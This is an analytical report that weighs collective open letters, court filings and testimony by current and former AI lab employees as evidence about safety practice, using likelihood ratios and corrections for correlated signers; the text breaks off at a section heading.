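# Collective open letters by current and former AI lab employees as evidence about safety practice

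## The letters, the court filings and what they might prove

Since 2023, groups of current and former employees of AI companies have made a series of joint public statements about their employers and their industry. Most were open letters addressed to a board, a government or the companies themselves. Twelve former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, addressed theirs to a federal court. The subjects range from the dismissal of a chief executive to the military use of AI. How much such a statement should change a reader's view of a company depends on the claim at issue. This report mainly considers claims about internal safety practice, meaning what a company does about safety out of public view. That covers the staff and computing power it assigns to safety, its tests and reviews before it releases a model, and its handling of employees who raise concerns.

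Outsiders can observe only part of a lab's safety practice. They can test a model after its release and read what the company published about its own tests, but neither will usually reveal that managers cut a test short or ignored a warning. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 open letter, pointed out that companies held non-public information about the adequacy of their protective measures and had only weak obligations to share it. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and a company that skips a voluntary safety test may break no law. SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, protects employees who report evidence of catastrophic risks to government authorities, as Encode (2025) explained in a coalition letter supporting the bill. Those reports go to officials, so the public still depends heavily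 on what employees choose to say publicly.

### Six statements, 2023 to 2026

The earliest of the main statements followed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, the chief executive, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times's *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The letter, addressed to the board, called for Altman's return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not independently confirm that all the signatures came from employees, according to its story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

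The 2024 letter usually called Right to Warn had thirteen signers. Three months later, a larger group signed a statement backing SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very expensive models and protected employees who spoke up about risks. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported about 120. The bill's sponsors used "120+" on 29 September in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), their announcement of the veto.

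In a court filing in April 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a judge to hear from twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing it for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, listed all twelve by name. Most had worked in AI safety, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or policy. The judge later refused Lessig's request.

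Two much larger letters followed in 2026. In February the Pentagon was pressing Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that their competitor Anthropic had refused, and employees of the two companies responded with a letter titled We Will Not Be Divided. The number of signatures rose from just over 200 in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* to more than 450 in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It was nearly 900 when Fortune (2026) covered the letter in March, and almost a thousand in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

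*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, called for governments to have the means to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools to use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signers on the day of publication in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the public list. Five days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in *Open letters about AI development*.

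| Statement | Date | Signers | Anonymous | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reinstatement letter | 20 November 2023 | 747 of 770 staff | No figure reported | OpenAI's board | Resign and bring back Altman |
| Right to Warn | 4 June 2024 | 13 | 6 | AI companies | Four commitments to protect staff who raise concerns about risk |
| Employees' statement on SB 1047 | 9 September 2024 | 113, later more than 120 | Some, number not reported | The public, with the bill before California's governor | Support for the bill |
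| Former employees' brief | 11 April 2025 | 12 | 0 | Federal judge in Musk's suit | A hearing for their case against OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit roots |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February 2026 | Almost 1,000 | About half, at 450 signatures | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | Refuse use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | 1,134, later 1,324 | 267 of the 1,134 | US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |

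### Belief, freedom to speak and safety practice

An open letter or court filing by lab employees may be evidence of what its signers believe, how freely a company's staff can speak, or what the company does about safety. The same letter can settle one of these questions while providing almost no evidence about another.

The signers' beliefs are the easiest thing to establish from a letter. Some people sign because colleagues press them to, or for tactical reasons, but few put their names to a text they reject. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore strong evidence that more than a thousand people in the industry think the world may need a way to slow AI development. It is much weaker evidence that they agree on anything more, because the comments some signers attached differ a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist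 at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, thought that American support for the effort mattered to the liberties of the free world.

The list of signers is often better evidence than a letter's text of whether employees feel free to speak. Five of the thirteen signers of Right to Warn were working at an AI company at the time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed openly. The other four, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, and every named signer from OpenAI had already left. One would expect that pattern if OpenAI's staff feared retaliation, and the signers wrote that some of them did. A coalition of whistleblower advocates later cited the letter to Congress, in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), to support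 its point that insiders face enormous barriers. When the letter came out, OpenAI responded that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. Staff could have had that hotline and still feared retaliation, since a channel for private complaints does not make it safe to criticise an employer in public.

A long list of names is harder to interpret. By akrolsmir's count, 867 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* openly on the first day, but they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other senior executives. OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Employees of those two companies were not defying their employer by signing, so their names are poor evidence that they could have criticised its safety tests as easily. The SB 1047 statement is more useful. Tech.co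 relayed a newspaper's finding that 37 of its signers worked for companies opposed to the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some employees were evidently willing to contradict their company on public policy, though that is milder than accusing it of a particular failure.

Letters are weakest as evidence about internal safety practice. An employee has to see or hear about what the company did or failed to do, then sign a text that everyone else in the group can accept, and information is lost at each step. The public list for *Pacing the Frontier* includes a recruiter and an account executive as well as heads of safety teams, and there is no reason to suppose that a recruiter sees a model's pre-release tests. Drafting for a group also tends to remove details that only two or three members can vouch for. What remains may not concern a company's conduct. Axios quoted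 the SB 1047 signers as saying it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. That judgment about what companies can do doesn't show whether a given company had run the tests.

The reinstatement letter, signed by 97% of OpenAI's staff, is very strong evidence that employees wanted Altman back, or at least preferred his return to the alternatives they faced. But it is nearly worthless as evidence of how carefully OpenAI reviewed its models, because employees would have had much the same reasons to sign whether the reviews were thorough or careless.

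### The likelihood ratio

That last comparison is an informal use of the likelihood ratio: how probable a statement would be if a claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means that the statement was equally likely either way, and it should change nobody's mind. As the ratio rises above 1, so does the statement's evidential weight, meaning how far it should change a reasonable reader's confidence in that claim. (A ratio below 1 counts against the claim.)

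Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that a company skipped a safety review before releasing a model. Suppose also that employees issue a certain kind of statement after 60% of skipped reviews and 20% of completed ones, which makes the statement three times as likely if the company skipped the review. In 1,000 such releases, the company would skip the review in 300 and complete it in 700. Employees would issue the statement after 180 of the skipped reviews and 140 of the completed ones. A reader who sees one of these 320 statements should therefore put the chance of a skipped review at 180 in 320, or about 56%.

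The shortcut is to work in odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Here the odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, which is again a probability of 56%. A ratio of 1.2 would have raised the probability from 30% to only 34%, and a ratio of 10 would have raised it to 81%. Reaching 90% would take a statement 21 times as likely if the company had skipped the review as if it had not. These ratios are invented for illustration. With a real letter, the reader has to estimate the ratio, and a rough estimate is often the best available.

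When employees publish a statement, only the ratio of the 60% to the 20% affects how much it should change the reader's estimate. If confidentiality agreements made employees so cautious that they spoke up after 6% of skipped reviews and 2% of completed ones, a statement would still raise the estimate from 30% to 56%. The absence of a statement, however, should lower the 30% to about 18% at the more outspoken company but only to 29% at the cautious one. So where employees mostly keep quiet whatever happens, the lack of an open letter gives almost no reassurance about safety practice.

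The ratio also depends on both the statement and the claim being assessed, so a reader has to estimate it afresh for each claim. The reinstatement letter has a very high ratio for the claim that OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, but a ratio close to 1 for the claim that OpenAI neglected its safety reviews. Naming an event, date, document or figure tends to raise a statement's ratio, because other people can check such details and false ones are more likely to embarrass the signatories. Any motive to sign regardless of the facts moves the ratio back towards 1.

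### Letters, briefs, declarations and testimony

The legal form of a statement affects the ratio too, mainly through what its authors risk by getting something wrong.

An open letter has no legal standing of its own, and its signers take no oath. An amicus ("friend of the court") brief gives a judge advice from someone who has an interest in a case but is not a party to it, according to the U.S. Courts definition reproduced in Public.Law's *amicus curiae*. The brief is argument and does not itself count as evidence. A declaration is a written statement of fact that the signer dates and certifies as true under penalty of perjury. Under the U.S. Code's *Unsworn declarations under penalty of perjury*, it generally has the same force as a sworn statement. Testimony is a witness's answers under oath, and the other side can usually cross-examine the witness. The Federal Rules of Evidence, as reproduced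 by Indiana University, limit ordinary witnesses to matters within their personal knowledge.

The threat of a perjury charge deters deliberate falsehoods but does much less to prevent honest mistakes. Cross-examination and the rule on personal knowledge are better suited to catching those mistakes, because they force witnesses to explain how they know what they claim.

The 2025 filing combined two of these forms. Alongside the brief for all twelve former employees was a three-page declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic. According to Goldman, Markov declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his involvement in making departing staff sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company. Markov could know first-hand what Altman had told staff, but he would have had to learn what Altman really knew at the time from documents or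 other people. Markov also concluded that Altman was probably lying about other important matters, including the sincerity of OpenAI's commitment to its charter, a public statement of principles in which it promised to prioritise safety research. The declaration is good evidence that Markov believed this, but his conclusion is an inference about Altman's character, and a reader interested in how OpenAI tested its models should give it far less weight than the account of what Altman said to employees.

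## What the Right to Warn letter asserts and what it leaves out

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* has fourteen sentences before its four demands. Each states a general belief or a factual claim, and some state both.

| Sentence, in brief | Kind |
|---|---|
| The signers work or worked at leading AI companies and believe in AI's potential benefits | Fact about the signers; belief |
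| They understand that the technology poses serious risks | Belief |
| The risks run from deeper inequality and misinformation to loss of control and possible human extinction | Belief |
| AI companies, governments and other experts have acknowledged these risks | Fact, on the public record |
| The signers hope that scientists, policymakers and the public can help to reduce the risks | Belief |
| Companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and special corporate structures will not change that | Belief |
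| Companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems, protective measures and levels of risk | Fact |
| They have weak duties to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society | Fact about the law |
| Not all of them will share it voluntarily | Belief |
| Without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold companies to account | Belief |
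| Broad confidentiality agreements stop the signers from voicing concerns, except to the companies themselves | Fact |
| Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity | Fact about the law; belief |
| Some signers reasonably fear retaliation, given past cases in the industry | Fact about the signers; belief |
| Other people have met these problems and spoken about them before | Fact, with no names given |

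Six of the letter's sentences state only beliefs, all of which someone could hold without having worked at an AI company. The argument for the demands rests mainly on four of the factual claims: that companies hold non-public information, that they have little duty to share it, that confidentiality agreements silence staff, and that some signers fear retaliation.

AI companies almost certainly hold non-public information about their protective measures, as the letter claims, but this is as true of careful companies as of careless ones. A company that tests its models thoroughly will have more unpublished results than one that barely tests them. The letter's claim that companies have only weak obligations to share this information is about the law, so anyone could check it by reading the statutes, and the signers' jobs gave them no special insight into it. Neither claim is a reason to think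 worse of any company's testing.

The signers were much better placed to know about the confidentiality agreements because they had worked under them. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reproduces a comment by Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded the AI evaluator METR. She explained that a confidentiality agreement covers anything an employee observed inside the company, while a non-disparagement agreement also bans criticism that draws only on public information. In the weeks before the letter appeared, OpenAI had promised to release former employees from their non-disparagement terms, but that did not free them to describe what they had seen at work. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that, the month after the letter appeared, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's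 agreements illegally restricted its staff.

Only the signers can vouch for their fear of retaliation. They cited a "history of such cases" as grounds for it but named no cases that outsiders could check. Daniel Ziegler, one of the letter's organisers, told the Associated Press that he had not feared speaking up internally when he worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021, according to its story in Newsday. His account is consistent with the letter, which attributes the fear only to "some of us".

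The claims about confidentiality and retaliation are evidence about one part of internal safety practice, how companies treat employees who raise concerns. They are almost no evidence about tests, reviews or resources. The letter comes closest to an accusation on those subjects when it refers to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Because it says "may", this phrase is consistent with every company having addressed them.

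### The four demands

The signers called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks. It will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits, such as shares that an employee has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
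3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can take concerns to those same bodies or to the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

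The Right to Warn letter's demands suggest that something was missing somewhere in the industry, but they were addressed to all AI companies and do not show what any particular company lacked. According to Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, the company already had an anonymous hotline for concerns about compliance with its safety policy.

The fourth demand caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, whom the blogger thezvi quoted at length, thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they liked. He predicted that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Askell disagreed, because colleagues had brought her into discussions of launches knowing that she might delay them. The blogger thought that the first three demands should be uncontroversial and that the fourth went too far.

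Achiam, who opposed the letter, also said that, as he understood the existing rule, staff at the leading labs had always been free to worry about AI risk in public as long as they did not share confidential information. If he was right, employees could say in general terms that they were worried but could not publish the internal facts that worried them. A public letter written under that rule would contain few specifics whether a company's tests were good or bad.

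### No incident, no date, no product

The Right to Warn letter gives few specifics. Its signers named no incident, team, budget or product, so readers cannot learn from it that a particular company failed in a specific way. The only date is the date of publication, and company names appear only beside the signatures.

News coverage tended to hide this. Fast Company's *OpenAI insiders’ latest open letter is a warning against AI* described a warning about "growing recklessness and secrecy", although neither word is in the letter. The accusation of recklessness came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter and a former OpenAI governance researcher, in a New York Times interview that NZ Herald republished. Senator Chuck Grassley stayed closer to the text when he wrote to OpenAI about its agreements, describing the letter as a demand that companies exempt employees from their non-disclosure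 agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public.

Some critics noticed the letter's lack of detail about safety. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, and offered the confidentiality agreements as one possible explanation. It also criticised people who sign such letters for failing to connect their worries to their companies' products and policies. Kristian Hammond, in *The Open Letter*, had expected an account of AI's dangers and was baffled to find a text about legal paperwork. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was more favourable. She told Fast Company that coalitions tend to produce vague language because their members disagree about what they can sign, but she did not find this letter "particularly wishy-washy". Her assessment fits the demands,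 which are precise enough for a company to accept or refuse, but what the signers wrote about safety is vague.

OpenAI's published response was vague too. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* printed a fuller version, in which the company pointed to its hotline and to a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and its own safety leaders. OpenAI was most concrete about its exit agreements, which were also the subject of the signers' most concrete complaint. It told Engadget that it had removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released all former employees from such agreements. In these statements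 OpenAI disputed none of the letter's factual claims and described no test or review.

### Five explanations for the silence

The more the signers would have withheld if they had known something specific, the less the letter's missing details should count against a suspicion that a company's safety practice was poor.

Suppose that a group like this one would know of a particular failure 60% of the time if practice were poor. Suppose also that it would wrongly believe it knew of one 5% of the time if practice were sound. If the group keeps back a share *r* of what it knows or believes, then:

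chance of no particulars if practice is poor = 1 − 0.60 × (1 − *r*)

chance of no particulars if practice is sound = 1 − 0.05 × (1 − *r*)

Dividing the first result by the second gives the likelihood ratio of the silence. The table applies this calculation to five explanations, each taken alone. The shares are rough guesses, and the percentages are rounded.

| Explanation | Share kept back | No particulars if practice is poor | No particulars if practice is sound | Ratio |
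|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality duties | 95% | 97% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Drafting for agreement | 90% | 94% | 100% | 0.94 |
| The signers' rule against unnecessary disclosure | 70% | 82% | 99% | 0.83 |
| A campaign to win the right to speak | 60% | 76% | 98% | 0.78 |
| Nothing specific to report, and nothing kept back | 0% | 40% | 95% | 0.42 |

Confidentiality duties would have kept the signers from disclosing most of what they knew. Jacob Hilton, a signer who had left OpenAI, credited the company for withdrawing its threat to employees' equity but wrote that staff might still fear being fired and sued for damages. Even so, on the day the letter appeared, the Times published Kokotajlo's allegation that Microsoft had tested a new model in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body meant to review major models before release. Microsoft denied the allegation.

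The need for wording that every signatory could agree to probably mattered nearly as much. Ziegler had left OpenAI three years earlier. Neel Nanda, who had worked at Anthropic before joining Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about at either company. He signed partly to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI. If the letter had accused OpenAI of skipping a particular review, Nanda would have had to vouch for something he was in no position to know.

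**The rule against unnecessary disclosure** comes from the fourth demand, where the signers accepted that people reporting concerns should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. It is a weaker restraint, because in the same passage the signers defended going to the public as long as no adequate process exists. A signer who knew of a rushed test might have thought it unnecessary to publish the details, but one who knew of an imminent catastrophe is less likely to have thought so. The signers' silence is therefore better evidence against a hidden emergency than against everyday neglect. Kantrowitz (2024), in *AI Employees Should Have a "Right To Warn" About Looming Trouble*, similarly attributed the departure of so many safety staff from OpenAI to unease about process, not to a "secret, unsafe breakthrough".

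The view that the letter was a campaign to win the right to speak fits what is known of the group's origins. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the group came together after Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Lawrence Lessig, the group's lawyer, told Gazetteer SF that he wanted to help former employees assert the freedom to identify risks that companies were not dealing with properly. Ziegler told the Associated Press that he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI" than in getting all the leading companies to accept more oversight. People with that aim do not need to make a case against one company. But a real example of a warning that an employer had suppressed would have strongly supported their demands, so the signers also had a reason to include one if they could.

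The letter's silence about specific failures is substantial evidence of sound practice only if the signers had nothing specific to report. If they had been free to speak, well placed to see failures and willing to describe them, a letter that described none would have been less than half as likely under poor practice as under sound practice. Nanda, one of the signers, says he had nothing specific to report.

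The reason the letter lacks particulars can greatly change its overall weight as evidence. Suppose that employees are twice as likely to publish some letter of this kind if safety practice is poor as they are if it is sound. If confidentiality explains the missing particulars, the combined ratio is 2 × 0.97, or about 1.9, and a reader who began with a 30% probability that practice was poor should move to about 45%. If the signers kept nothing back, the combined ratio is 2 × 0.42, or about 0.84, and the same reader should fall to about 27%, because the letter is then slight evidence that practice was sound.

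Several restraints operated at once on the real signers, so the share they kept back was probably higher than any single explanation implies, which puts the ratio for the silence close to 1. The ratio cannot exceed 1 in this model, whatever the value of *r*, as long as employees are more likely to know of failures where practice is poor. A gag on employees only makes their silence uninformative, although readers who distrust AI companies sometimes treat the lack of detail as sinister in itself. The terms of the gag may be evidence about the company, and a reader can judge those separately.

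### Why a vague claim gains little by surviving

Nobody has refuted the suggestion that companies "may be failing" to address the risks, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could. Kokotajlo's allegation about India was specific enough for Microsoft to answer that the tests had used no OpenAI model, and someone with access to the records could find out who was right.

The lack of a rebuttal makes a claim more credible only if companies would probably have rebutted the claim had it been false. Suppose companies publicly rebut 70% of false specific claims and, because they sometimes deny the truth, 20% of true ones. A true specific claim is then 80/30, or about 2.7, times as likely as a false one to go unrebutted. If companies rebut only 5% of vague claims, whether true or false, then true and false ones are equally likely to go unrebutted (95/95), so the lack of a rebuttal is no evidence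 that a vague claim is true.

The same applies to general assurances from companies, which can be true even if the signers' worry is also true. In September 2024, Senator Josh Hawley read Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, a passage from Sam Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI carried out extensive testing and outside review before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but that the question was how much was enough (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*).

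The signers were asking for permission to speak, so it seems unfair to blame them for not having spoken. Hammond was glib to ask what they had to lose and to suggest that they could write books. Kokotajlo had been prepared to forfeit equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, to avoid signing OpenAI's exit terms.

If confidentiality obligations made the signers withhold nearly everything they knew, their silence should not reduce the Right to Warn letter's weight, but it does not add any either. That leaves only the fact that they published the letter, which is weak evidence about testing. OpenAI's exit agreements had brought the group together, and its members would have objected to those agreements even if the company's tests had been excellent.

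### William Saunders before the Senate

William Saunders, one of the thirteen signers, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He had worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment team, later called Superalignment, before resigning that February. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) reprints the letter as an appendix, so readers can compare the two texts directly.

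Saunders's most specific claim was about security. He wrote that for long periods while he worked at OpenAI, vulnerabilities would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. (He said "employees" instead of "engineers" when he read the statement aloud.) He gave no dates and did not describe the flaws, but he named a model, estimated how many people could have taken it, and included himself among them. A software engineer is unlikely to be honestly mistaken about whether he could have bypassed a control, and if he was wrong, hundreds of former colleagues could have noticed. This claim deserves a ratio well above 1, and much higher than that of any claim in the letter.

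His claims about testing were less exact. In his written statement, he said that OpenAI had pioneered aspects of testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and he gave no example. Under questioning, he said that the company would start telling customers it would ship by a certain date, and that the amount of safety work was "determined after picking how quickly you want to ship". He added that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that might slow its researchers, because it wanted to maintain what it called "research velocity".

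This went further than Hilton's statement in June that teams carrying out OpenAI's testing policy "may have little recourse" if they did not get enough time, because Saunders was describing something he said did happen. But he did not name a model whose tests had suffered, and two honest employees could disagree about whether a given schedule left enough time. At the same hearing, Toner gave an example that others could check. She said that people inside OpenAI had raised concerns about whether the company fully met its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, which it released the day before a Google event. However, she had left the board by then and was passing on what others had reported, so Saunders was better placed to describe the company's routine.

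Saunders told the senators that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". Outsiders could confirm the departures. Fortune (2024) had reported in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most work) were still at OpenAI. Why they left is harder to establish. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people were "individually giving up", which fits Saunders's account, but he had signed the same letter and shared many of Saunders's grievances. According to NDTV, OpenAI assured senators who had questioned its practices that it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety. Only the company's records could show how much computing power the team requested and received.

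Saunders spoke under oath and answered senators' questions, although the questions were mostly sympathetic and OpenAI could not cross-examine him. The oath adds the least weight to his predictions and to claims he took from other people. For example, he told the senators that OpenAI's newest model, o1, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced o1 only days before the hearing, seven months after he resigned, so he could not have been reporting tests he had seen as an employee.

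The testimony also helps explain why the letter mentions no security flaw at any company. The flaws Saunders described dated from his time at OpenAI, which ended four months before the letter appeared. Unless he learned of them only after he left, he already had specific flaws to report when he signed the letter.

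## What the number of signatures adds

Saunders testified alone, but twelve other people had signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* with him. How much evidence their names add depends on whether the signers were independent, meaning that their judgments did not rest on the same source, the same discussion or one another. When signers are independent, a reader can multiply their likelihood ratios.

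Suppose that each of the thirteen was 1.5 times as likely to sign if a company's safety practice was poor as if it was sound. One such signature is weak evidence, and would move a reader from a 30% probability of poor practice to 39%. Thirteen independent ones would be overwhelming:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 … (13 times) ≈ 195

The same reader would now be almost 99% sure, which is far too confident for a letter that mentions no test, review or budget. Much of the error comes from treating the signers as independent sources, when eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI.

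### Correlated judgments

A standard correction replaces the number of signers, *n*, with a smaller effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the signers' errors. When *r* is 0, one signer's mistake makes another's no more likely, and when *r* is 1, the signers are either all right or all wrong.

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. If *n* people make independent errors of similar size, the errors partly cancel, and the variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to stray) is 1/*n* of one person's. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)/*n* of one person's. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable.

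With a correlation of 0.5, thirteen signers count as 13/7, or about 1.9, independent signers. Raising 1.5 to that power gives a combined ratio of about 2.1, which raises the reader's probability from 30% to 48% instead of 99%. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and for as many signers as *Pacing the Frontier* had on its first day, although that letter contained no accusation of poor testing against any company.

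| Correlation | 13 signers count as | Combined ratio | 1,134 signers count as | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 195 | 1,134 | A number with 200 digits |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 11 | 9.9 | 56 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people sign. At a correlation of 0.1 the limit is 10, and 1,134 signers have almost reached it, so another ten thousand would add less than a tenth of one independent signer. Thirteen signers with a correlation of 0.1 count for more than 1,134 with a correlation of 0.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones.

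Researchers have measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of additional judges by using AI models, whose verdicts can be checked against an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from three different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These figures can't be carried over to employees, but they make it unsafe to assume that accurate judges from different organisations must be independent.

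For an open letter, the formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every signer is equally well informed and that every pair of signers is equally correlated. Using the effective number, 1.5, as an exponent is a further approximation. It would be exact if the signers were like instruments with normally distributed errors that all gave the same reading. A signature carries less information than a reading, since a person either signs or does not. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the letter itself, because all the signers put their names to the same words.

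Assuming equal correlation can mislead badly. If ten of thirteen signers simply repeat what one colleague told them, while the other three each saw the relevant records separately, a reader who knew this would count four sources, for a combined ratio of about 5. But using the average correlation across all pairs, 0.58, in the formula gives an effective number of only 1.6 and a ratio of 1.9. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that the pattern of shared errors mattered as well as their average. Where a reader can find out who learned what from whom, that information is more useful than any guess at *r*.

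### Do numbers count without independence?

Philosophers have argued over whether a person who merely follows someone else's opinion adds any evidence for it. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether it is reasonable for a layperson to side with the larger group when experts disagree. He gave the example of a guru whose blind followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already taken account of the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs.

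For two people, X and Y, who both assert a claim, his argument comes down to this:

combined ratio = X's ratio × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

Suppose an engineer says that managers cut a test short, and a colleague has an 80% chance of backing the engineer whether or not it happened. The colleague's signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.8, or 1, so it adds no evidence. The same is true if the colleague backs the engineer only 40% of the time in both cases. But if the colleague checks the test log first, then signs 80% of the time if the test was cut short and 40% of the time if it was not, the signature doubles the odds that the test was cut short.

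Alvin Goldman argued that a second person's agreement can add evidence even if it isn't completely independent of the first person's. The second person may reach the claim by a separate route, as a second eyewitness does, or may hear the first person's reasons and test them. Goldman also concluded that a small group could outweigh a larger one if its members were more reliable and less dependent on one another.

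David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general, and gave a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the reply with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who repeat the forecast may know little about weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so their trust is evidence that the forecaster has a good record, which a stranger may not know about.

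Jennifer Lackey extended the argument in 2013. She distinguished people who parrot a source from those who rely on it "autonomously", by checking its reliability, watching for reasons to doubt it and comparing its claims with what they already know. In her view, an autonomous follower's agreement can add support even when the belief depends completely on the source.

In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett defended the older view by asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. Suppose a student copies an answer from a classmate after judging her reliable. The copied answer gives an observer new evidence only if the observer did not already know that the student trusted her. An observer who did know would have just as much reason to believe the answer if the student were ill on the day of the exam and never copied it.

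In one of his cases, millions of people sex chickens by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Their unanimous verdict deserves 90% confidence, the same as one person's, because they all make the same errors even though none of them has copied anyone.

Barnett has the stronger argument about what an extra opinion is worth once everything else is known, but readers of an open letter seldom know everything else. They have usually never heard of the engineer whose account the others accepted, so Coady's point matters to them. Colleagues who sign on an engineer's word are telling strangers that they consider the engineer careful. If the engineer's account would have a ratio of 10 coming from a careful observer and 1 coming from a careless one, any number of people vouching for the engineer's care can raise the ratio towards 10, but it can go above 10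 only if somebody looks at the test.

A signature that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily add evidence either. In another of Barnett's cases, a student rolls a die to decide whether to copy a classmate's answer or write down the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but his answer gives no further evidence to anyone who has seen hers. Much the same is true of an employee's signature if it depends on whether an email arrived during a holiday.

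### The Condorcet jury theorem

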